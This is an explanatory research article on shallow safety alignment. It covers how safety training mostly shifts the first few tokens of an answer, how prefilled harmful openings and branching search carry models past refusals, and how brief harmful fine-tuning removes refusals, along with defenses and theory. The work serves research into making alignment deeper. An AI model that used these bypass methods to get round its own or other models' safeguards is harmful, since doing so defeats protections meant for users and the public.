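# Shallow safety alignment and search that branches past early refusals

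## Next-token prediction, refusals and safety training

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, estimating at each step which piece is likely to come next. Before companies release these models as chat assistants, they train them to refuse harmful requests, such as help with a crime. This training works well when someone asks directly, but measurements show that it mostly changes the first few words of an answer, a pattern researchers call shallow safety alignment. Search is one of several ways to get an answer past its opening without a refusal. In search, software tries many partial answers and continues from the ones it rates highest.

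### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from this distribution, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-token answer takes 300 rounds. The part of the answer already written is called the prefix, and each new token depends on both the request and the prefix.

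It follows that the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a request x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

p(answer | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, "cannot" a probability of 0.8 after "I", and "help" a probability of 0.5 after "I cannot". The probability that its answer opens with "I cannot help" is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36. For long answers this product becomes tiny, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, which is a sum with one term per token.

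If training cuts the probability of some first token from 0.9 to 0.01, every answer that begins with that token becomes 90 times less likely, even if no later probability changes. Training can therefore make many answers rare without making the model any less able to finish them once they have begun.

### Base models and safety training

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Given a harmful request, a base model produces a plausible continuation of the text, which is often the harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment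 Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, put 330 harmful requests to two small base models and got harmful answers to 68.6% of them from Meta's Llama-2-7B and 85.4% from Google's Gemma-7B. The versions that the two companies had trained to refuse gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1%, respectively.

A model that has had this further training is called a safety-trained model, or an "aligned model" in many papers. Developers mostly use three training methods, often one after another.

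In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers given the tokens before it. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. If the written answers to harmful requests are refusals, the model learns to refuse.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, then trained a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people ranked higher. After that the language model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores each one, and training shifts probability toward answers like those that scored well. The quantity to be maximized, averaged over the model's own answers, is

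reward(answer) − β × log [ p_new(answer) / p_ref(answer) ]

where p_new is the probability under the model in training, p_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β sets how much weight the second term carries. That second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In the recipe of Ouyang and colleagues the reward is a single score for the finished answer, while the penalty applies at every token.

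Ouyang and colleagues measured this penalty from the model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used an early version of the method, measured it from the original pretrained model. People often describe it as a penalty for leaving the base model, which is a slight simplification.

Nothing in this procedure is specific to safety. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, and left the harder choices for later. A model trained this way refuses only if the people or models comparing responses prefer refusals.

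Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result, which is that the best possible solution to the RLHF objective above has a simple form:

p_new(answer) is proportional to p_ref(answer) × exp(reward(answer) / β)

So the ideal trained model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The ratio between the two models' probabilities therefore gives the reward, up to a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when two answers to the same request are compared, so the model can be trained directly on pairs of answers. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. For safety training, the preferred answer might be a refusal and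 the other a harmful reply.

### How much two models differ at one position

Because both models produce a next-token distribution at every position, one can ask what safety training changed position by position. Researchers give both models the same request and the same prefix and compare the two distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × ln [ p(t) / q(t) ]

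Here p is the safety-trained model's distribution and q is the base model's, the order Qi, Panda and colleagues use. The divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Take a simplified case with only two options at the start of an answer, a refusal or anything else. The base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the safety-trained model 99% of the time. The divergence is

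0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.90) ≈ 2.27 − 0.05 ≈ 2.2 nats

Now take a choice further into the answer between two ways of continuing a sentence. The base model splits 55/45 and the safety-trained model 60/40:

0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.55) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.45) ≈ 0.052 − 0.047 ≈ 0.005 nats

The first divergence is more than 400 times the second. At the first position, a typical choice by the safety-trained model is about nine times as probable as under the base model, and at the later position it is about half a percent more probable.

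The divergence depends on the order of the two models. Swapping them in the first example gives 3.8 nats instead of 2.2, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same order. The divergence also measures the size of a change but not its purpose. A chat model may differ from its base model deep into an answer because it has learned to use a politer tone or more lists, which raises the divergence without making the model safer. A divergence near zero is easier to interpret, because it means the safety-trained model will write more or less what the base model would have written at that position.

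### How researchers count harmful answers

Divergence compares probabilities, so to find out whether a model gives harmful help, researchers give it a fixed set of harmful requests, judge whether each answer is harmful, and report the share that are. A widely used set is HEx-PHI, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* from the lists of forbidden uses in Meta's and OpenAI's policies. It has 30 requests in each of 11 categories, 330 in all, though some later work uses 300 requests in 10 categories. The share of harmful answers is called the harmfulness rate when nobody is attacking the model and the attack success rate when somebody is.

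Having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so the judge is usually another language model. The HEx-PHI procedure uses OpenAI's GPT-4, which receives the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and returns a score from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). Qi, Zeng and colleagues counted only the 5s, so an answer that contained plainly prohibited material but stopped short of what the user wanted would score 4 and not count toward the rate.

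One older, cruder method looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any answer without them as a successful attack. Qi, Zeng and colleagues describe a request for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism. The model wrote an article concluding that no such link exists. The phrase check flagged it as harmful, but GPT-4 gave it a 1, and human readers agreed with that score. Toxicity filters, another older method, can miss harmful instructions that are politely worded. GPT-4 gave the top score to 91.8% of answers from a model whose refusals the researchers had deliberately trained away, while three such filters flagged between about 2% and 10%.

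Modern judges do better, but how much better depends heavily on which answers they grade. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on 400 answers. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful answers a judge catches with the share of the answers it flags that are harmful, ranged from 81% to 92.5%. On a second set, which contained no outright refusals, one widely used judge was right in only 65% of the cases it called successful attacks. Judges make mistakes on answers that do not refuse but are still vague, irrelevant or useless.

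*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. Its human raters read 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked harmful, and found 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these answers, did only slightly better than chance on average. The result means that judges are weakest on the strange, half-compliant text that attacks tend to produce. It does not mean that they are useless on an ordinary mix of answers, because the first judge had filtered out all the easy refusals and left only hard cases.

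The effect on reported numbers is simple to work out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected attack success rate as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attack truly works 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The reported rate will be 14%, nearly three times too high. A judge can also have different error rates on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected rates come out at 46% and 60%.

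Repeated tries also raise the measured success rate. If one answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 independent answers is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues put each of 160 published requests, unaltered, to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 fifty times and counted a success if any of the fifty answers passed the judge. The success rate was 83%, close to the 88% that earlier researchers had reported for their best attack on that model, though with a somewhat different judge. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one asking how the subscription model of adult websites works. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) likewise scores only the worst of many answers to each request, so its rates are not comparable with rates from a single try.

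Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one of fifty harmless answers to the same request. This problem affects any method, including search, that generates many candidates and keeps the one a judge scores highest.

### Answers that have already begun

Prefilling means supplying the opening of the model's answer and letting the model continue it. Developers have used it for ordinary purposes, such as making an answer start in a data format like JSON. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer accept a prefill as the last turn of a conversation.

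When the supplied opening is the start of a harmful answer, the model begins writing after the point where it would normally have refused. A search may also get past that point without supplied text, by trying many continuations and extending those that score well. Does safety training still have much influence on what the model writes from there?

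## What it means for safety training to be shallow

Safety training is shallow when it changes the base model's next-token probabilities mainly over the very first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment in a paper first released in June 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The opposite is deep safety alignment, in which a model can recover, or return to a refusal after a harmful answer has begun.

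### Two definitions

Qi and colleagues illustrate the idea with an extreme case. Take a harmful request x and a harmful answer whose first token is h₁. Training lowers the probability of h₁ to 0 and leaves the probability of everything after it at 1:

p(answer | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest | x, h₁) = 0 × 1 = 0

The model never gives this answer on its own. But a language model computes a next-token distribution for any prefix, including one it would never write. If someone supplies h₁, the model therefore completes the harmful answer with certainty. Testers who only send requests and read the replies would find nothing wrong.

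Two models can be equally unlikely to give a harmful answer and still differ greatly in how deep their alignment is. Suppose the answer is 100 tokens long and both models give it a probability of about one in a million. Model A gives the first token a probability of 0.000001 and every later token a probability of 1. Model B gives every token a probability of 0.87, and 0.87¹⁰⁰ is also about one in a million. If the first ten tokens are already written, model A finishes the answer every time, while model B finishes it about once in 280,000 tries. Alignment is deep in this sense if the rest of a harmful answer stays improbable however much of it is already written, or at least up to some large number of tokens.

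This definition does not fix how many tokens count as "few" or how small a later change has to be. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a formal version in two parts. Safety training is shallow if, for any tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, however small, there are positions t₁ and t₂, with t₁ no later than t₂, such that

KL[ p_data(next token | x, first t tokens), p_safe(next token | x, first t tokens) ] < ε₁ for all t < t₁

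‖ p_safe(next token | x, first t tokens) − p_base(next token | x, first t tokens) ‖ < ε₂ for all t > t₂

Here p_data is the distribution of answers in the safety training data, p_safe is the safety-trained model, p_base is the base model, and the double bars measure the size of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Before t₁ the safety-trained model matches its training data, so it opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. After t₂ it predicts nearly the same next tokens as the base model. The definition does not constrain the tokens between t₁ and t₂. Without the requirement on early tokens, a base model with no safety training would count as shallowly aligned.

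Strictly, the definition puts no limit on t₂, so any model meets the requirement on late tokens if t₂ is past the last token of its answers. The definition is informative about a particular model only when t₂ is small compared with the length of an answer, and we can only find that out by measuring.

Whether closeness to the base model is dangerous depends on how the base model would continue from the given prefix. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues argue that counting tokens from the start gives an incomplete picture, because a short harmful passage placed far into a refusal can also make the rest of the answer harmful.

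### How base models continue a refusal

Safety-trained models of the time tended to open their refusals with the same few words. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI. A safety-trained version of Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

They then gave the base models openings like these to continue. The table shows the share of answers that the GPT-4 judge found harmful.

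| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

With the best opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, the same rate as Google's safety-trained Gemma with no opening supplied. This is probably because, in ordinary writing, people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by just raising the probability of a few opening tokens, since the model already knows how to continue from them.

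Longer openings worked better than short ones, presumably because a sentence that starts with "I cannot" can still continue in many ways. *SafeCOMM* (2025), a study of models fine-tuned on telecommunications text, gives "I cannot, but ..." as an example of how a model may start to refuse and then answer anyway.

The experiment shows that changing only the opening would be enough to score well on this test, but it doesn't show that Meta's and Google's training changed only the opening. The score also counts only full compliance as harmful, so a base model that rambled without helping would be scored as safe as one that refused clearly.

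Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, found something similar with two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They prompted each model to write a short assessment and a decision to comply or refuse before every reply. When they overwrote the decision with a refusal, every reply in 104 test conversations was safe, even before they had trained the models for this format. But both models had already been through chat training, so this is weaker evidence about what pretraining alone provides.

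Ma and colleagues also did the reverse, overwriting the decision with one to comply. The models without the extra training became much less safe, while those with it stayed far safer. The extra training had changed how the models wrote the reply as well as which decision they made, so a method that works mainly through an early commitment can still have some effect on what follows.

### Divergence along a harmful answer

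Qi and colleagues tested whether existing safety training had taken the shortcut by comparing safety-trained and base models at each token of harmful answers. Safety-trained models rarely write such answers, so the researchers generated one for each HEx-PHI request with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models was much higher at the first few tokens of these answers than at later ones.

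Qi and colleagues describe this as safety training spending most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens, which is true only in a loose sense. The total divergence between two models' complete answers to a request is

KL(whole answers) = sum over positions t of the average KL at t

where the average runs over prefixes that the safety-trained model writes itself. The curve averages over prefixes from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead. At the first position the prefix is empty, so the two averages are the same. After that they separate, because the safety-trained model would almost never have written those prefixes. Adding up the curve does not give the total change that training made, and the curve cannot show what share of that total falls on the opening. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, a mathematical account of the causes, works with the average over the model's own prefixes, so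 its theorems concern a different quantity from the one in the curve.

The curve on harmful text is more relevant to prefilling and search because it compares the models at points where the expected refusal has not appeared.

The predictability of later tokens cannot fully explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model agree more as a harmful answer goes on. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model further on examples of recovery, its divergence from the base model became much higher at the later tokens of the same harmful answers.

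Even so, a low divergence at each later position does not prove that the model will carry on with a harmful answer. Suppose that at every token the safety-trained model has a 2% chance of breaking off into a refusal, and the base model a 0.01% chance. The divergence is

0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.0001) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.09 nats

On a graph, this would look nearly flat beside the first-token divergence of 2.2 nats in the earlier example. Yet over 100 tokens, the safety-trained model has an 87% chance of breaking off at some point. Because small differences add up over a long answer, researchers have to test behavior separately. When Qi and colleagues did, the safety-trained models often continued a harmful opening.

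### What further training changes first

Comparing two finished models shows where they differ, but not whether refusals depend on those differences. Changing the model and seeing what happens to its refusals tests this more directly.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests (a separate evaluation of the same model had given 0%). The rate rose to 22.4% after two gradient steps (single updates to the model's weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of the training answers were by far the least probable under the original model, so they produced the largest updates. In the fine-tuned model's own answers, the next-token distributions also differed most from those of the original safety-trained model at the first few positions.

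Harmless training data had a milder effect of the same kind. Training for more than 600 steps on a dataset of database queries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 14.9%, and it had reached 13.6% after the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues suggest this happens because chat training makes a model very confident that it should open with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples go straight to the answer. Correcting the opening takes large updates, which may also disturb the refusal openings.

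If refusals really do depend on the first few tokens, then holding those tokens in place should protect them. Qi and colleagues changed the training method so that each token's influence on an update carries the weight

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d = log [ p_original(token) / p_new(token) ]

The weight, which is always 1 in ordinary fine-tuning, starts at 1 here and falls as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original safety-trained model. A larger β makes it fall faster. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for later tokens. Once a token is ten times as probable as it was, its weight is about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 after that. The model can therefore keep learning the later part of an answer, while its first five tokens change much less.

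On the 100 harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning brought the rate of harmful answers to 88.9% and the constrained method held it to 4.6%. For Gemma the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constrained runs also used a warm-up, however, which means that the first ten updates were smaller than the rest. The ordinary runs in this comparison had none. Further runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat separate the two changes:

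| Further training on | Ordinary | Ordinary, with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Harmless database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

With harmful answers as the training data, warm-up alone made no difference, the constraint alone cut the rate by about two thirds, and the two together brought it almost back to the starting level. With examples that taught the model to be obedient, neither change was enough without the other. With dialogue summaries, warm-up alone accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and the constraint alone had almost no effect. The evidence that the first few tokens matter therefore comes mostly from the harmful data.

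Another comparison varied where the constraint applied. With the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, training on harmful answers brought the rate to 86.2%. Tightening the constraint at only the first five positions reduced the rate to 4.6%, which was enough to preserve most refusals. The tight setting of 2 at every position reduced it further, to 0.5%, but a model trained this way on school mathematics problems solved only 2.1% of them, compared with 37.4% when only the first five positions were tightly constrained. These runs did not test the reverse case, with a tight constraint on later tokens and a loose one on the first five, so they don't show whether a constraint helps only at the start.

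The results show that when a model receives a request in the normal way, whether it refuses depends heavily on the probabilities of the first few tokens of its response. A model that keeps those probabilities may still continue a harmful opening that someone else has supplied.

Later work on protecting models during fine-tuning applies the same idea in other ways. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects the tokens to protect by their identity rather than their position. These include "I", "can", "'t", "request" and "assist" for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and "I", "cannot" and "fulfill" for Gemma-2-9B. Stock refusals use these words, so in practice selecting by identity and selecting by position protect much of the same text. *DataShield* (2026) filters the data instead of changing the training method. When models were fine-tuned on harmless examples that it had rated as low-risk, their responses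 to HEx-PHI requests stayed very close, token by token, to those of the original safety-trained model.

### Other kinds of shallowness

People often mention shallow safety alignment together with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Qi and colleagues summarize the hypothesis as the claim that alignment training changes only the format in which a model interacts with users. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), the main evidence was that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant.

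That hypothesis is about what a model learns in training, while shallow safety alignment is about where in an answer the model's behavior changes. Either can hold without the other. Training could teach a model only a new tone and still change its word choice in every sentence, which would be superficial but not shallow. It could also teach new facts that appear late in answers while changing refusals only at the first token.

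*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), by Lin and colleagues, comes closer, because it also compares models token by token. A chat model first writes an answer, choosing its most probable token each time. The researchers then check how the base model ranks each of those tokens given the same prefix. A token is unshifted if the base model also ranks it first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. Most of the shifted tokens were linking words, polite phrases and safety disclaimers, according to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*. Qi and colleagues note that the differences fade as an answer gets longer.

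This result resembles the divergence curve but supports a different claim. Lin and colleagues did not focus on safety, and they took their prefixes from the chat model's own answers. If the model refuses, every later token in the comparison belongs to a refusal, so the result does not show what the model would do in the middle of a harmful answer. Ranks also miss some changes in probability. A token that the base model already ranked first counts as unshifted even if training raises its probability from 40% to 95%. Lin and colleagues also drew a different lesson, that examples in the prompt might do much of what alignment training does. *The Imitation Game* (2026) later applied the ranking method to models trained on reasoning and mathematics, and found that reinforcement learning disturbed the base model's token choices much less than supervised fine-tuning did. It did not test the models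 on harmful requests.

Shallowness can also refer to layers of the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the last one turns the result into scores for each possible next token. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) keeps all the other layers of a base model fixed and adjusts only the last one to imitate an aligned model. The paper calls what this captures superficial knowledge, much of which is style. But the last layer operates at every token, so a change confined to it can affect the whole answer. Training could also alter every layer and still have a visible effect only on the first word.

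The same distinction applies to a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) tries to preserve information about the user's intent in these representations throughout an answer. A model might still represent a request as harmful fifty tokens into its reply without that information much affecting the next token. Measuring divergence between output probabilities could not detect that information. Researchers also use "depth" to mean how well safety behavior survives later training, which Qi and colleagues mention as a separate dimension. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) divides explanations of why safety behavior is fragile under later training into those based on the geometry of training updates and those based on shifts in a model's outputs.

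### Measurements on newer models

Qi and colleagues chose Llama-2 and Gemma because they judged that, among open models, these two had safety training closest to that of the leading commercial systems. Both models are now old and small. Several groups have since published divergence curves for newer models, but each changed the comparison in some way.

The closest replication is *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). It compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on HEx-PHI requests and found a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. The divergence was measured while a model was generating text, not along a fixed set of harmful answers. The decline fits the earlier finding, though the late value is still more than a quarter of the early one.

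Some of that remainder is probably due to style. Bach and colleagues also counted tokens that the base model rated higher than the safety-trained model did, and most of the common ones were punctuation, formatting marks and ordinary words. In harmful contexts the count fell from 45 at the first positions to 35 from about the fifteenth on, and in harmless contexts it fell from 30 to 25. They describe the models used for these counts as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which come from different releases, so some of the difference may not come from safety training.

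*SafeCOMM* measured the divergence between three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data and base models without safety training. On harmful requests from that field, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and then fell quickly. This matches the original pattern, but fine-tuning had already weakened the safety of these models.

Ma and colleagues started with a chat model that could already refuse, so the curve isolates what their training added. The effect of that training was spread over the assessment that comes before the reply, peaked near the decision and then faded. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a model with a copy of itself that was given extra context in its input. This comparison measures the effect of the added context at each position, not the effect of safety training.

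Results are mixed for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) measured the divergence along these chains for two earlier safety-trained models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, and found it either low throughout or steadily falling. The paper's own training method kept the divergence higher along the whole chain. These results suggest that shallowness depends on the training method.

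We found no replication of the original design, which compares a pretrained base model with its safety-trained version on a fixed set of harmful answers, for Llama-3.1, Qwen3 or any larger recent open model, or for Claude, GPT or Gemini models. Outside researchers could not easily run it on the commercial models, because it requires the full next-token probabilities of both the released model and its base model, which the companies generally do not make available. Evidence about depth in current commercial models therefore has to come from how they behave after an answer has begun.

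## Why later tokens stay close to the base model

Most explanations of shallow safety alignment claim either that the model hardly ever reaches the middle of a harmful answer during training, so it never learns what to do there, or that it can learn little from the later tokens it does see. The evidence does not yet show which matters more.

### Answers that training never visits

Qi and colleagues gave an informal explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and they wouldn't naturally write one that starts explaining a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the language model writes itself. Once the model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful text for training to penalize.

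Suppose the model writes 64 answers to each harmful request and complies in 1% of them. On average, fewer than one of the 64 answers continues from a compliant opening. If the rate falls to 0.01%, such an answer appears about once in 156 requests.

If the training data keeps later tokens close to the base model, different data should change that. When Qi and colleagues added examples in which the response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, divergence from the base model increased at later tokens.

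The explanation fits DPO less well. A DPO pair for safety training can include a complete harmful answer as the rejected response, and the update pushes against every token in it. The model therefore trains on the middle of harmful answers even if it would never write such answers itself.

### The training signal at each token

Young replaced the informal argument with an exact formula. Each finished answer has a harm score between 0 and 1. An unfinished answer has an expected harm:

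h_t = average harm score of the finished answer, given its first t tokens

The average runs over the ways the model itself might continue. Before the model has written anything the value is h₀, and each token then changes it by

Δ_t = h_t − h_(t−1)

Suppose the expected harm before the first token, h₀, is 0.25. The model opens with "I" 75% of the time, which lowers the expected harm to 0.05, and with "Sure" 25% of the time, which raises it to 0.85. Weighted by their probabilities, the changes of −0.20 and +0.60 sum to zero. The expected change is zero at every token because h_(t−1) is the probability-weighted average of the values h_t can take.

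Training reduces average harm by adjusting the model's weights. A token's score function is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives the gradient of average harm (the direction in which it increases fastest) as an average over the model's responses, where each response contributes its harm score times the sum of its tokens' score functions.

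Young writes the harm score as h₀ plus all the changes Δ, and multiplies out. Most of the products average to zero. Any change before token t is a fixed number by the time the model picks token t, and the score function averages to zero over the model's choices. Any change after token t averages to zero whichever token the model picked. Only the change at token t itself remains, so

gradient of average harm = sum over t of the average of Cov(h_t, score function at t)

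The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together across the possible tokens at position t, and the average is over prefixes the model generates. A position therefore contributes to training only if the choice of token there affects the expected harm. If the expected harm is 0.85 whichever token comes next, for example, the position contributes nothing.

Suppose the first k tokens always determine the harm score. The expected harm then stops changing after position k, so the covariance is zero and no later position contributes to the gradient. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. This horizon depends on the model as well as the request, since the averages are taken over the model's own answers.

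For positions where the outcome is nearly settled, Young defines the harm information I_t as the average of Δ_t². The size of the gradient at position t is at most √(I_t × F), where F is a limit on how sensitive the token probabilities are to the weights. The sum of the harm information over all positions equals the variance of the harm score.

### A two-token example

Take answers that are only two tokens long. The first token complies with probability p and otherwise refuses, which makes the answer harmless. After a compliant first token, the second makes the answer harmful with probability q. The expected harm starts at pq and becomes either q or 0 after the first token. By Young's definition, the harm information is

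first token: q² × p(1 − p)

second token: p × q(1 − q)

Both claims about why training neglects later tokens correspond to factors in the formula for the second token. The factor p is how often the model gets past the opening, as in the informal explanation. The factor q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the outcome still is. It is zero when q is 1, in which case the harm horizon is at the first token.

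Suppose q is 0.5 and supervised fine-tuning on written refusals has lowered p from 0.5 to 0.01 without affecting q. After a compliant opening, the model still gives a harmful answer half the time, but the harm information at the second token has fallen from 0.125 to 0.0025, leaving a fiftieth of the earlier amount for further training. At the first token, it has fallen from 0.0625 to about 0.0025. Since the two positions end up nearly equal, harm information in this case explains why late training stalls but not why the opening changes more.

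A high q can explain that. Suppose training reduces the average harm pq by taking small steps on the log-odds of p and q, with no other penalty. If both start at 0.5, they reach 0.01 together. If q starts at 0.95 instead, it has only dropped to 0.93 by the time p reaches 0.01. In this second case, a compliant opening nearly always leads to harm, so nearly all of the benefit comes from changing the opening.

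### When the opening does not settle the harm

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to standard objectives when harm has a short horizon, and that better optimization or more data would not deepen it. This is right when the harm horizon is exact, but real answers often have no exact horizon. An answer can open with harmless background and reach the dangerous details at the end, or it can sound compliant but contain nothing useful. Even a refusal may not settle whether the answer is harmful, since base models sometimes give a harmful answer after "I cannot".

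In practice, a reward model supplies the harm score, and Young notes that it may have its own horizon. A reward model that gives answers lower scores for a compliant opening, regardless of what follows, would create an early horizon in training even if the actual harm came later.

For answers without an exact horizon, Young has a theorem about where training ends up. Training minimizes

λ × average harm + KL(trained model, base model)

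where λ is the weight on harm. For small λ, the divergence at position t is at most of the order of λ² × I_t, so positions with little harm information stay close to the base model. But a small λ describes a weak penalty that barely moves the model. Actual safety training is much stronger: it took Llama-2-7B from answering most harmful requests to answering none.

Under a strong penalty, the ideal solution from the first section applies, and each answer's probability is proportional to p_base(answer) × exp(−λ × harm). In the two-token example with p = 0.5, q = 0.95 and λ = 5, the ideal model complies at the first token 5% of the time. When it complies, it goes on to a harmful answer 11% of the time, compared with 95% for the base model. The best solution here is deep, since it changes the second token as well as the first. Small training steps approach it slowly because the signal at the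 second token shrinks along with p. In such a case, shallow alignment is the result of unfinished training, and more training on compliant openings should help.

The same example shows how averaging over the model's own answers can hide changes at later tokens. At the second token, the divergence is 2.3 nats after a compliant opening but only 0.12 nats averaged over all openings, because the ideal model rarely opens that way.

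### Refusals that continue themselves

Lyu and colleagues use the term "autoregressive consistency" for base models' tendency to continue whatever they have begun. After "I cannot fulfill", a base model already predicts more refusal, so training on the rest of a written refusal changes it little.

Later tokens plausibly stay close to the base model because supervised training has less effect on tokens the model already considers likely. When a training example contains a token that the model gives probability p, the push on that token's raw score (its value before conversion to a probability) is 1 − p. The push is 0.95 for a refusal's first word with probability 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later word with probability 0.99.

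Lyu and colleagues state this as a theorem. They assume that after some early position, the base model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, in both refusals and harmful answers. The sensitivity of late token probabilities to the weights is then below C × √(2ε), where C limits the sensitivity of the raw scores. They use this bound to show that late positions stay close to the base model over many steps of supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The argument covers DPO because the late tokens of a rejected harmful answer are also predictable.

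Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of answer, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, not close to 1. They point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where the probability is split among many possible wordings, but accept that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption. With ε at 0.5, the bound becomes C × 1, which any next-token distribution satisfies, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the measured probabilities.

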